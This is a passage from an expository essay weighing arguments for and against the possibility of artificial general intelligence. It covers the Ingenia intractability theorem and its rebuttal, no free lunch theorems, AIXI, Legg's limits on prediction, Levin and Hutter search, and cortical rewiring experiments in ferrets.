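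Landgrebe and Smith thus reject Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. Their argument doesn't fit neatly into Guerzhoy's scheme, because much of it concerns what engineers can write down rather than what a computer could do with the right program. It comes closest to the claim that human intelligence isn't computable.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. Turing, by contrast, proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction, so it covers every possible program. Landgrebe and Smith review the known kinds of mathematical model and find them all inadequate, which gives a reason to expect difficulty but doesn't exclude a new kind of model. They argue that such a model would require a revolution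 greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He also thinks they set the standard too high. For example, they want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say the problem is that nobody can model even a parrot that masters a new situation while looking for food.

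Simon uses hurricanes to show why AGI may not require a model of a particular brain. Meteorologists may never be able to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can still build a model that produces storms with the typical behaviour of hurricanes. Someone who hopes to live on as software would need a copy that predicts what they in particular would do. AGI only needs human-level intelligence and does not have to be as complex as a human.

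Landgrebe and Smith's second argument doesn't depend on copying brains. They argue that people cope with complex systems all around them, and that a computer would need an adequate model of those systems to do the same. Simon questions how well people cope. Nobody can reliably beat the stock market, and the best tools we have for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are good enough for coping, computers can have them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either.

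The premise that engineers need a predictive model seems the weakest part of the case. Evolution produced the brain without a model of it. Developers of neural networks set up a training process, test the result and keep what works. They don't work out in advance what each parameter should do, and they often can't predict what the network will answer. Rapaport similarly points out that people built steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves count as systems that mathematics can't fully analyse.

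Landgrebe and Smith could make the weaker claim that a machine doesn't have to copy a brain, but must be complex in the same seven ways to do what people do. Simon takes this possibility seriously, but sees no clear reason why digital systems couldn't have those features. The Game of Life, a program that switches the squares of a grid on and off by simple rules, produces elaborate patterns that are hard to predict. Neural networks change their parameters during training, sometimes chaotically or nearly so. If no digital system is complex enough, Simon suggests neural organoids, small assemblies of living brain cells that researchers can program. Organoids certainly have these features, so an artificial system might still reach general intelligence even if ordinary computers could not.

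## A claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith called AGI mathematically impossible without proving a theorem, but a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij does offer one. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say in the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, which roughly means that it would take impossibly long. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and their proof allows for a fast program that behaves as people do. They claim that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to find one.

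### The engineer's problem

Ingenia's data are pairs, each consisting of a situation, such as a question, and something a person might do in that situation, such as give a particular answer. Van Rooij and colleagues write both as strings of ones and zeros, and use n for the length of the situation's string. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up.

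The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program at most K bits long that computes an algorithm A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. If people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and A has to do slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success stays within the same kind of limit.

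These standards are very low, and other assumptions make the task even easier. The data contain no errors or bias. Ingenia knows that a suitable program exists and may use any method to find it, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is hopeless under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for a company that trains its models on text from the internet.

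A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, n³ steps take a thousandth of a second when n is 100, while 2^n steps take 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The theorem therefore depends on a slightly stronger form of the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, which also covers methods that make random choices.

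### The proof

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies examples, each with n bits and a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit k. They also promise that one of two things is true:

1. A fast program of length k or less predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of length k or less, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

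When n is 100 and c is 0.1, the extra term in the second case is about one in ten billion billion, so the best short program is almost no better than tossing a coin. We have only the examples, so we would have to find the perfect predictor before we could tell it from a coin. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. If Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, anybody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

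1. Treat the n bits as a situation, the label as the behaviour and k as the limit on program length.
2. Run Ingenia's method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples. About 40,000 are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from a coin.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, since the method may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
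5. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no short program beats chance.

These steps are all fast, so together they would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If no fast solution to that problem exists, then Ingenia's method doesn't exist either.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", because developers will either use a fast training method, which can't solve the problem, or stop a slow one early. Either way, the system will differ from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks, and careful tests will keep exposing the differences. They also reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, because defending that claim would require a method that is sure to find the right program in a realistic time.

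They argue that building the system out of specialists wouldn't help. Even if engineers could quickly model each human ability separately, they couldn't quickly combine the models, because the two steps together would be a fast method for modelling the whole, which the theorem rules out. If this is right, a system that builds its own solvers would fail when it tried to coordinate them, if not earlier. But the argument depends on the theorem and on the assumption that it applies to human behaviour.

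Van Rooij and colleagues still want to use computation to study the mind. For example, if a theory of human reasoning implies that an everyday inference would take longer than a lifetime, the theory needs revising. They object to treating an AI system as an explanation of human thought just because it behaves like a person. Van Rooij and Guest make a comparison with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. Their objection could be right even if the theorem doesn't apply to people.

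### Human behaviour and arbitrary patterns

The main rebuttal is Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a version of which appeared in 2026 in Computational Brain & Behavior, which had published the theorem. Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. When they introduce Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance examples come from. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those examples, in which case the five steps would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

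The proof does work if Ingenia's method has to succeed "regardless of the distribution", as the original appendix requires. But then the theorem is about a learner that can pick up any pattern a short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have long thought that no fast learner can do this, and people may not be able to either.

Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct label for an ImageNet photograph", the mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify these photographs should be intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also imply that a system can't tractably learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, although a program only has to average the brightness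 values to do this.

The theorem's low standard creates a similar difficulty. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of up to 100 characters. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a random one would hardly ever be something a person might say. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would easily beat chance, because people might say that in reply to almost anything. Read literally, then, the standard can be met for actual human conversation without any learning. Van Rooij and colleagues could demand a closer likeness, but they would then need to prove that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn to that higher standard.

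Hirahara's hard cases are also very unlike conversation. When a short program fits the data perfectly, the label depends only on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits such data. Each example gives one equation about which positions count, so with 100 random bits, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a short program would also fit.

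The difficulty therefore comes from the limit on length. Van Rooij and colleagues interpret that limit as the computer memory Ingenia has, and accept that Ingenia could buy more. In Hirahara's cases, enough extra memory would make a good predictor easy to find. But Hirahara also explains that standard assumptions in cryptography imply that some patterns are hard to learn even when the learner may produce any program that runs fast.

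### What a repaired proof would need

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions from which a fast process could draw samples, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that this restriction is significant. Human behaviour presumably meets it, since people respond to most situations within seconds. But a fast program can also produce many kinds of behaviour that people never do, such as printing endless strings that break every rule of grammar, or scrambling each situation with a cryptographic function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Because the restriction rules out very little, the existence of an unlearnable distribution within it is almost no evidence about whether human behaviour can be learned. Guerzhoy compares this to calling one logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general kind are NP-hard. Some puzzles of that kind are easy, such as those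 in which every condition involves at most two unknowns.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematically precise definition of human-like behaviour. The definition would also have to cover a family of possible distributions, because if D is a single distribution and some program reproduces it, a very fast "learning method" can ignore the data and print that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but the theorem is supposed to cover methods that nobody knows yet.

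A method that prints the answer has the strongest possible inductive bias. Useful learners have weaker ones, such as the assumption in many vision networks that an object looks much the same anywhere in a picture. Guerzhoy argues that a proof would have to address the possibility that some learner's assumptions suit human behaviour as well as this assumption suits photographs. No theorem rules out such a learner, though perhaps nobody will ever find one.

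Another possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow instructions. A person with pencil and paper could carry out a cryptographic procedure, and a learner that saw only the inputs and outputs might never learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that learning might become much easier if the data included the person's intermediate steps. It's also unclear whether people can carry out every possible procedure, rather than just well-known ones. If the training data contained computer code for all the procedures people use, a learner could probably rely on that code.

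Leaving out information can make any learning problem impossible. Guerzhoy's example is a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used once to encode a message. Without the pad, neither a program nor a person can predict the coded message, so this doesn't show a difference between machines and people. To repair the proof, someone would have to identify behaviour that people can learn from the available evidence and machines can't.

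### The fact that people exist

Guerzhoy's argument from the origin of human language also applies to the theorem. Anyone who thinks that producing beings who talk is intractable has to accept either that P = NP or that human language was an extraordinary accident. Guerzhoy considers the first much more reasonable, since a few computer scientists do doubt that P ≠ NP. A simpler option is to reject the premise that producing human-like beings is intractable.

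This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no process could produce human-level intelligence in a realistic time. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, which is about learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution had no human behaviour to copy, and it took billions of years. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore accept everything evolution achieved and still expect that engineers will not match it within a few decades.

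Children are a closer comparison, since they learn to speak within a few years, largely from what they hear and see other people do. Their success shows that a physical learner with the right starting assumptions can acquire human behaviour quickly, even though no learner could acquire every possible pattern quickly. But evolution shaped children's brains, so their success doesn't show that engineers can find equally good starting assumptions.

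An AI system may not need to imitate people anyway. AI-by-Learning requires a program that does what people might do, but AGI only has to succeed at the tasks that people can do. For example, the best moves of a Go program that learned by playing against itself may be ones that no person would make.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI. If the usual assumptions about hard problems are correct, no method can quickly learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. That limit applies both to a single general algorithm and to a system that builds its own solvers. Both would have to rely on assumptions that suit the problems they face, and nobody has proved that the problems people can solve are too varied for such assumptions to work.

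## What mathematics proves about universal and specialised methods

Unlike the Ingenia theorem, several mathematical results about general methods have proofs that nobody disputes. Some limit what any one method can do. Others show that a single short program could, given enough time, find a good solver for almost any precisely stated problem. People disagree about how much these results matter for real-world problems.

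### The no free lunch theorem

Suppose there are three closed boxes, A, B and C, and each may contain a prize. There are eight possible arrangements, which can be written as 000 to 111, with 1 for a prize and 0 for an empty box. One searcher opens the boxes in the order A, B, C, another opens them in the order C, B, A, and both stop at the first prize. A third person looks inside A and B and guesses that C has the same contents as B.

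| A | B | C | Boxes opened, starting with A | Boxes opened, starting with C | Guess that C matches B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no prize | no prize | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |

Both searchers first find a prize in the first box they open in four cases, in the second in two and in the third in one. Starting with A is better for 100 and 110, and starting with C is better by the same amounts for 001 and 011. A searcher who chooses each next box after seeing what the last one contained gets the same totals. The guesser does no better than a coin toss because, whatever A and B contain, two arrangements remain possible, one with a prize in C and one without.

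Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that the same thing happens with any finite number of places to search and any finite set of values to find there. For any two search methods a and b,

Σ E(Φ | f, m, a) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, b)

Each problem f is one way of assigning a value to every place, and the sum runs over all such problems. The number of different places the method has looked in is m, and E(Φ | f, m, a) is the expected score of method a at that point. The score can follow any rule that depends only on the values found. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore lose to it by as much in total on the others. For example, in a search for the highest value, always moving towards lower values does as well, averaged over all possible problems, as always moving towards higher ones.

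A similar theorem covers learning from examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates it with a function that has 19 possible outputs. The learner has not yet seen the function's value for 16 of the inputs, and about 288 quintillion functions fit the values it has seen. These functions divide equally among the 19 possible values of the next output, about 15 quintillion for each, so the data give no reason to prefer one value over another.

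The theorem assumes that every possible problem is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that it also holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems, but only if rearranging the contents of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. The three arrangements with one prize (100, 010 and 001) meet this condition, and every searcher needs two boxes on average to find the prize. Suppose instead that somebody always fills the boxes from the left, so the possible arrangements are 100, 110 and 111. Moving the single prize from A to C gives 001, which isn't in the set. A searcher who starts with A always finds a prize in the first box, while one who opens C, then B, then A still needs two boxes on average.

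Very few sets meet the condition. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements meet it. With ten boxes, 2,047 out of about 10^308 do. Real problems aren't a random selection, so these fractions prove little on their own, but Igel and Toussaint add that ordinary facts about real problems are enough to break the condition. For example, on most maps the highest and lowest points are never neighbours, but shuffling the places could put them side by side.

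Someone who knows that the boxes fill up from one end, but not which end, still has no reason to start with A rather than C. Wolpert and Macready make the general point that a problem's having structure doesn't justify choosing a particular method unless the designer knows what the structure is and builds it into the method.

### Do real problems have enough in common?

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues use the theorem to argue for specialised systems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also draws on it to argue that any definition of general learning must first state which tasks are likely to come up, and is therefore not universal. By contrast, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) write in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorems "should play no part" in deciding which assumptions to build into a model, because they average over a world completely unlike ours.

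Their argument depends on compression. A file of a million zeros has a very short description ("print a million zeros"), but at most about one in a million possible files of a given length has a description even 21 bits shorter than the file itself. Real data are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image collections and in tables from many fields, and most of the labels shrank well below the size random labels would need.

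They also looked for a matching bias towards simplicity in the networks. They trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for photographs, on tables of data about clicks, airline delays and other subjects, with each column turned into a pixel. The network performed well even though the columns had no spatial layout, and a mathematical bound based on the simplicity of its solutions accounted for almost all of its success. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas than to those that need long ones. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, produced simple patterns more often than chance would.

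Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already replied to arguments of this kind. A preference for short descriptions is itself an assumption about which problems are likely, so its success is consistent with the theorem. Wolpert's example is the practice of testing several methods on data they haven't seen and keeping the best, which is how the bakery's coordinator could choose a forecaster. A contrary scientist might keep the worst one instead. It's difficult to construct a problem where keeping the worst works better, but the two practices perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Practically every scientist relies on keeping the best, although nobody has stated precisely what has to be true of the world for this to work.

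The two sides agree on the mathematics. Wolpert is right that every method needs an assumption about the world, and Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that one assumption, that simple patterns are common, works in many unrelated fields. The theorem therefore rules out a method that does well on every conceivable problem, which few people are seeking, but there could still be one that does well on nearly all the problems people care about.

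The experiment with tables is better evidence for a general way of building solvers than for a general solver. A network trained to predict airline delays can't predict clicks, so only the design and the training method carried over from one table to the next. The experiment also doesn't show that a vision network was the best choice for either task.

Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how reliably a computer could choose the design automatically. Suppose it trained 100 million models and kept whichever did best on 20,000 test examples. With a probability above 99%, the winner's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate. So automatic selection needs few examples, though training 100 million models would take an impractical amount of computation.

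Sterkenburg and Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), offer a way to reconcile general methods with the theorem. They point out that the theorem treats a learning algorithm as something that receives only data. Many standard algorithms also need a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the problem. The same algorithm can forecast bread sales with one model and earthquakes with another, and we can reasonably expect it to do as well as possible with whichever model it gets. But somebody has to supply the models, and a system that is general on its own would have to find them.

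### AIXI, the best possible agent

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments. An environment μ whose shortest program is K(μ) bits long gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well, but gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging a decision-maker across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

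With unequal weights, some agents do better than others on average. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, with a very simple learner. The learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it picks the action that has brought the most reward so far, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it gets some reward in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue gets reward only in chess. Environments with shorter programs also get more weight. If the shortest program for chess had 1,000 bits and the shortest program for some trivial game had 20, the trivial game would have 2^980 times the weight.

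The simple learner improves if it can remember more and plan ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers just its next reward will climb only by accident.

The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. Before each action, it weights each environment μ that fits its experience so far by 2^(−K(μ)). It then works out every possible future in each of these environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its performance eventually becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

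No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, we would have to run all the shorter programs and check what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all the ones that don't, so we can't always rule out a program even after it has run for a year without a result.

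Even if somebody supplied K, working through every possible future would take far too long. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) mentions a version that a computer could run in principle. It is better than any other agent limited to programs of l bits and t steps, but it takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If l is 100 and t is 1,000, that is about 10^33 steps, or 40 million years on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second.

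The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But a difference of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 10^30, so the same agents might rank differently under two reasonable languages.

AIXI is a strong argument that, in principle, generality doesn't require specialised parts. But it doesn't show what an agent needs in order to act within a reasonable time.

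### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Perhaps a program could fall short of AIXI and still learn to predict any sequence that a computer can generate. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short proof that this is impossible. Take any program p that reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next symbol. Then build a sequence by running p at every step and writing down the opposite of its prediction:

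x_(n+1) = 1 − p(x_1 … x_n)

The predictor is wrong every time. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

Suppose p predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 1 if there is a tie. Its first prediction is 1, so the sequence that contradicts p starts with 0. Now 0 is more common, so p predicts 0 and the next symbol is 1. That makes a tie, so p predicts 1 and the next symbol is 0. The result is the simple alternating sequence 010101…. A program that always predicts a change from the last symbol would get this sequence right from the second symbol on. But if its first prediction is also 1, it would get every symbol of 000000… wrong.

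Random predictions don't solve the problem, because the sequence can continue with whichever symbol p is less likely to choose, and p will then be right no more than about half the time.

Another program can easily predict each of these sequences by running p and reversing its answer. So every computable sequence has a predictor that works, but no predictor works for all of them. The proof applies to fixed collections with a coordinator and to systems that build their own solvers, because each is, as a whole, one large program. The proof also applies to people if human thought is computable.

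This limit is mild for most purposes. A sequence that defeats p at every step has to track p's predictions exactly, and the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. Opponents do respond, and somebody who has worked out exactly how you choose in rock, paper, scissors can beat you every round.

### How complicated a powerful predictor has to be

Legg then asks whether a simple predictor could at least learn all the simple sequences. A predictor learns a sequence, in his sense, if it makes no more mistakes after some point. He proves that if p learns every sequence whose shortest program has at most n bits, then

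K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. So a predictor that can learn everything up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. This follows from the diagonal argument. A program for the sequence that defeats p needs only p and a short instruction to reverse its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p were much simpler than n bits, that sequence would be one of those p is supposed to learn.

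Legg also describes a predictor close to this minimum. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and makes the same prediction as one that has matched the sequence so far. Some of these programs get stuck and stop producing symbols, so the predictor must be given in advance the number that never get stuck, which no program can compute for every n. When n is 1,000, writing this number down takes about 1,021 bits.

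Legg concludes that no elegant and highly general theory of prediction exists that a computer could follow, even with unlimited time and data. This seems to weigh against a simple algorithm for intelligence, although a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, it can learn a million random digits that repeat for ever, because it only has to detect the repetition.

The difficulty comes from sequences that take extraordinarily long to generate. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that fits. Legg calls the sequences it can't learn "practically impossible to compute", so they are unlikely to matter. The difficulty is therefore a weak argument against a short general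 algorithm for the real world. Speed is a much stronger argument, because this short predictor would need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next prediction after 100 symbols.

Legg's last theorem limits what people can prove about powerful predictors. If a consistent formal system can express the claim that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then there is a number m such that the system contains no proof of this claim for any predictor when n is above m. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and programming language.

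To see why, suppose there were such a proof for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found this one, then print the predictor. The program would need only the rules of the formal system and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. The predictor would then have a short description, but a predictor that powerful needs about a million bits, which is a contradiction.

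Developers could still find such a predictor by trial and error, but they couldn't prove how powerful it was. Legg expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental, and companies already develop neural networks largely by experiment. The same limits apply to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

### Searching for the solver instead of the answer

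Many problems have answers that are slow to find but quick to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but a few seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 works. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal method for such problems. Levin search runs every possible program at once and checks whatever answers come out, until one is correct. It gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, so short programs get more time than long ones. If a program p solves the problem, Levin search takes at most

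2^(l(p)) · time_p(x)

where l(p) is the length of p and time_p(x) is how long p takes on input x, including the check.

Nobody has to know p beforehand, and the factor 2^(l(p)) does not grow with the input. But the factor is enormous for any realistic program. It is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit one. For a program of a thousand eight-bit characters, it has more than 2,400 digits.

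The large factor in Levin search's running time prevents a contradiction with the no free lunch theorem, although a universal solver seems likely to break some version of it, as *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) remarks. Suppose somebody hides a prize at random in one of a million boxes. The fastest solver is a program that opens the right box, say number 734,921. Specifying the box takes about 20 bits, and 2^20 is about a million, so Levin search is no better than opening the boxes one after another. It helps only when a short program can find the prize, which means it has an inductive bias towards problems with short solvers.

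Hutter's algorithm avoids the large multiplying factor and also works on problems where checking an answer is slow. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, or from a slow program that solves it, and does three things at once.

1. With 10% of its computing time, it goes through all possible proofs. It looks for a proof that some program p always gives the answers the specification requires and finishes within a time limit t_p.
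2. With another 10%, it calculates these time limits for the input it has to deal with, and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that currently has the lowest limit. It runs it for one step, then starts again and runs it for two, then four, then eight, until the program finishes.

The main change from Levin search, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, is that the algorithm searches through proofs instead of programs. For every program p that has such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

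5 · t_p(x) + d · time_t(x) + c

where time_t(x) is how long it takes to calculate the limit t_p(x), and c and d depend on p but not on x. Time limits are often very quick to calculate, so for large enough inputs only the first term matters. One short program is then at most about five times slower than the best solver that anybody could prove correct and fast.

Hutter gives the example of multiplying two square grids of numbers with n rows each. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. An undiscovered method might need only a number proportional to n² log n. If such a method exists, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most about five times as long on large enough grids.

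The catch is in the constants. If the proof about p is L bits long,

c = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²)

where O(L²) stands for a number that grows like the square of L. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters, c is more than 10^300 steps. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10^35 by now. The constant d is also huge, because it doubles with every extra bit in the program or in the formula for its time limit. Hutter himself calls the bounds on both constants "tremendous".

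In the earlier calculation of when a specialised solver is worth building, c would be the building time. Hutter's algorithm can save its progress and so spend this time only once, but a bakery could never use the solver often enough to make up for 10^300 steps. Hutter suggests that better theorem-proving programs could reduce the constants, since listing every possible proof is about the slowest way to find one.

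The algorithm also can't use a working program unless there is a proof that it works. A neural network that recognises cats has no such proof, because nobody has a formal specification of what a cat looks like. Hutter states that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which include much of what people want from an assistant, such as a tactful letter. He can't drop the demand for proofs, because Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of longer and faster ones.

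A short algorithm therefore already exists on paper that is both general and able to generate specialised solvers. Since a universal method is possible, the dispute between the two views has to be about which methods are efficient on real problems.

Experience is the most promising way to reduce the cost. In the 1980s Ray Solomonoff, whose work on prediction Hutter and Legg built on, noticed that a system which has solved many problems can describe a new solver more briefly by reusing parts of old ones. Once it has a routine for sorting a list, for example, it only needs to refer to the routine by name. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible gain from training data D on a new problem with solution h is

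log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the amount of information, in bits, that the solution and the data have in common. Forty bits in common can make the search about a trillion times faster.

Achille and Soatto also prove that the number of bits saved can't exceed the complexity of whatever process generated the data, so a world that followed one very short rule would offer little to learn. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that simplicity helps, because the two results are about different situations. Simple patterns help a learner make accurate guesses about things it can't check. Achille and Soatto assume that the system can check every answer, so it could always succeed by brute force, and experience gives it a stock of useful facts and methods. They warn that a system with enough computing power could score well on tests by brute force without learning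 anything it could reuse, and recommend measuring success per unit of time.

As a rough calculation, suppose a solver takes a million steps to run, and a computer that does 10^18 steps a second searches for it for twelve days. Levin search could then find about 60 bits of the solver, or between seven and eight characters of code. The designers have to build in the rest, or the system has to have learned it already. A single learner could cover a wide range of problems with little computation if what it learns in one field supplies most of the bits it needs in others. But if every field needs its own long list of facts and methods, even an excellent general learner will spend most of its effort building specialists.

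## What the human brain shows

A universal method exists in theory, but it would take far too long to use. The human brain learns a wide range of useful things in a reasonable time, so its structure is direct evidence about one design that works. Researchers have found signs that the brain has a common way of learning, highly specialised parts and something like a coordinator.

### One learning method across the cortex

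The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, carries out much of the processing for seeing, hearing, speaking and planning. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the cortex has much the same layered structure everywhere. Perhaps every part of it processes its input in the same way, and visual cortex handles vision only because its input comes from the eyes.

A LessWrong essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, develops this idea into a theory of the whole mind. In this theory, people are born with a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learn everything else. The essay contrasts this with the view of Cosmides and Tooby, who think evolution supplied many specialised programs.

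If the theory is right, auditory cortex should learn to see when it receives signals from the eyes. Researchers tested this on ferrets, whose brains are very immature at birth. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* (2012) explains that surgeons damage a region where fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to a relay station deeper in the brain. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the relay station, which passes their signals to auditory cortex.

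The rewired auditory cortex came to look partly like visual cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, reported that it contained groups of cells that respond most strongly to lines at the same angle, a basic feature of normal visual cortex.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of the brain to find out whether the ferrets experienced these signals as sights or sounds. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared on their normal side and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left. They could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish stripes of different widths,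 though their vision was less sharp than normal.

The researchers confirmed which pathway the ferrets were using by damaging parts of the brain. Damage to the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference. After the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed, the ferrets largely stopped responding to the lights but still responded to sounds.

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results but deny that auditory cortex took on a new function. They argue that each part of the cortex is limited in the jobs it can take on, even early in life. Detecting a light requires only very general processing, which auditory cortex may already do for sounds. The test with stripes goes a little beyond detection, but it doesn't show that the ferrets used the cells that prefer particular angles.

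Makin and Krakauer quote the original researchers' suggestion that the primary sensory areas, where sensory signals first arrive, perform similar operations whichever sense the input comes from. This is close to Mountcastle's idea, at least for those areas. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that seeing and hearing share some processing, but weak evidence that the same method also produces language or planning.

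Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes. The LessWrong essay cites brain scans in which they processed the echoes mainly with cortex normally used for vision. Other scans have shown activity in the visual cortex of blind people reading Braille. The essay concludes that the brain can assign its parts to entirely new tasks.

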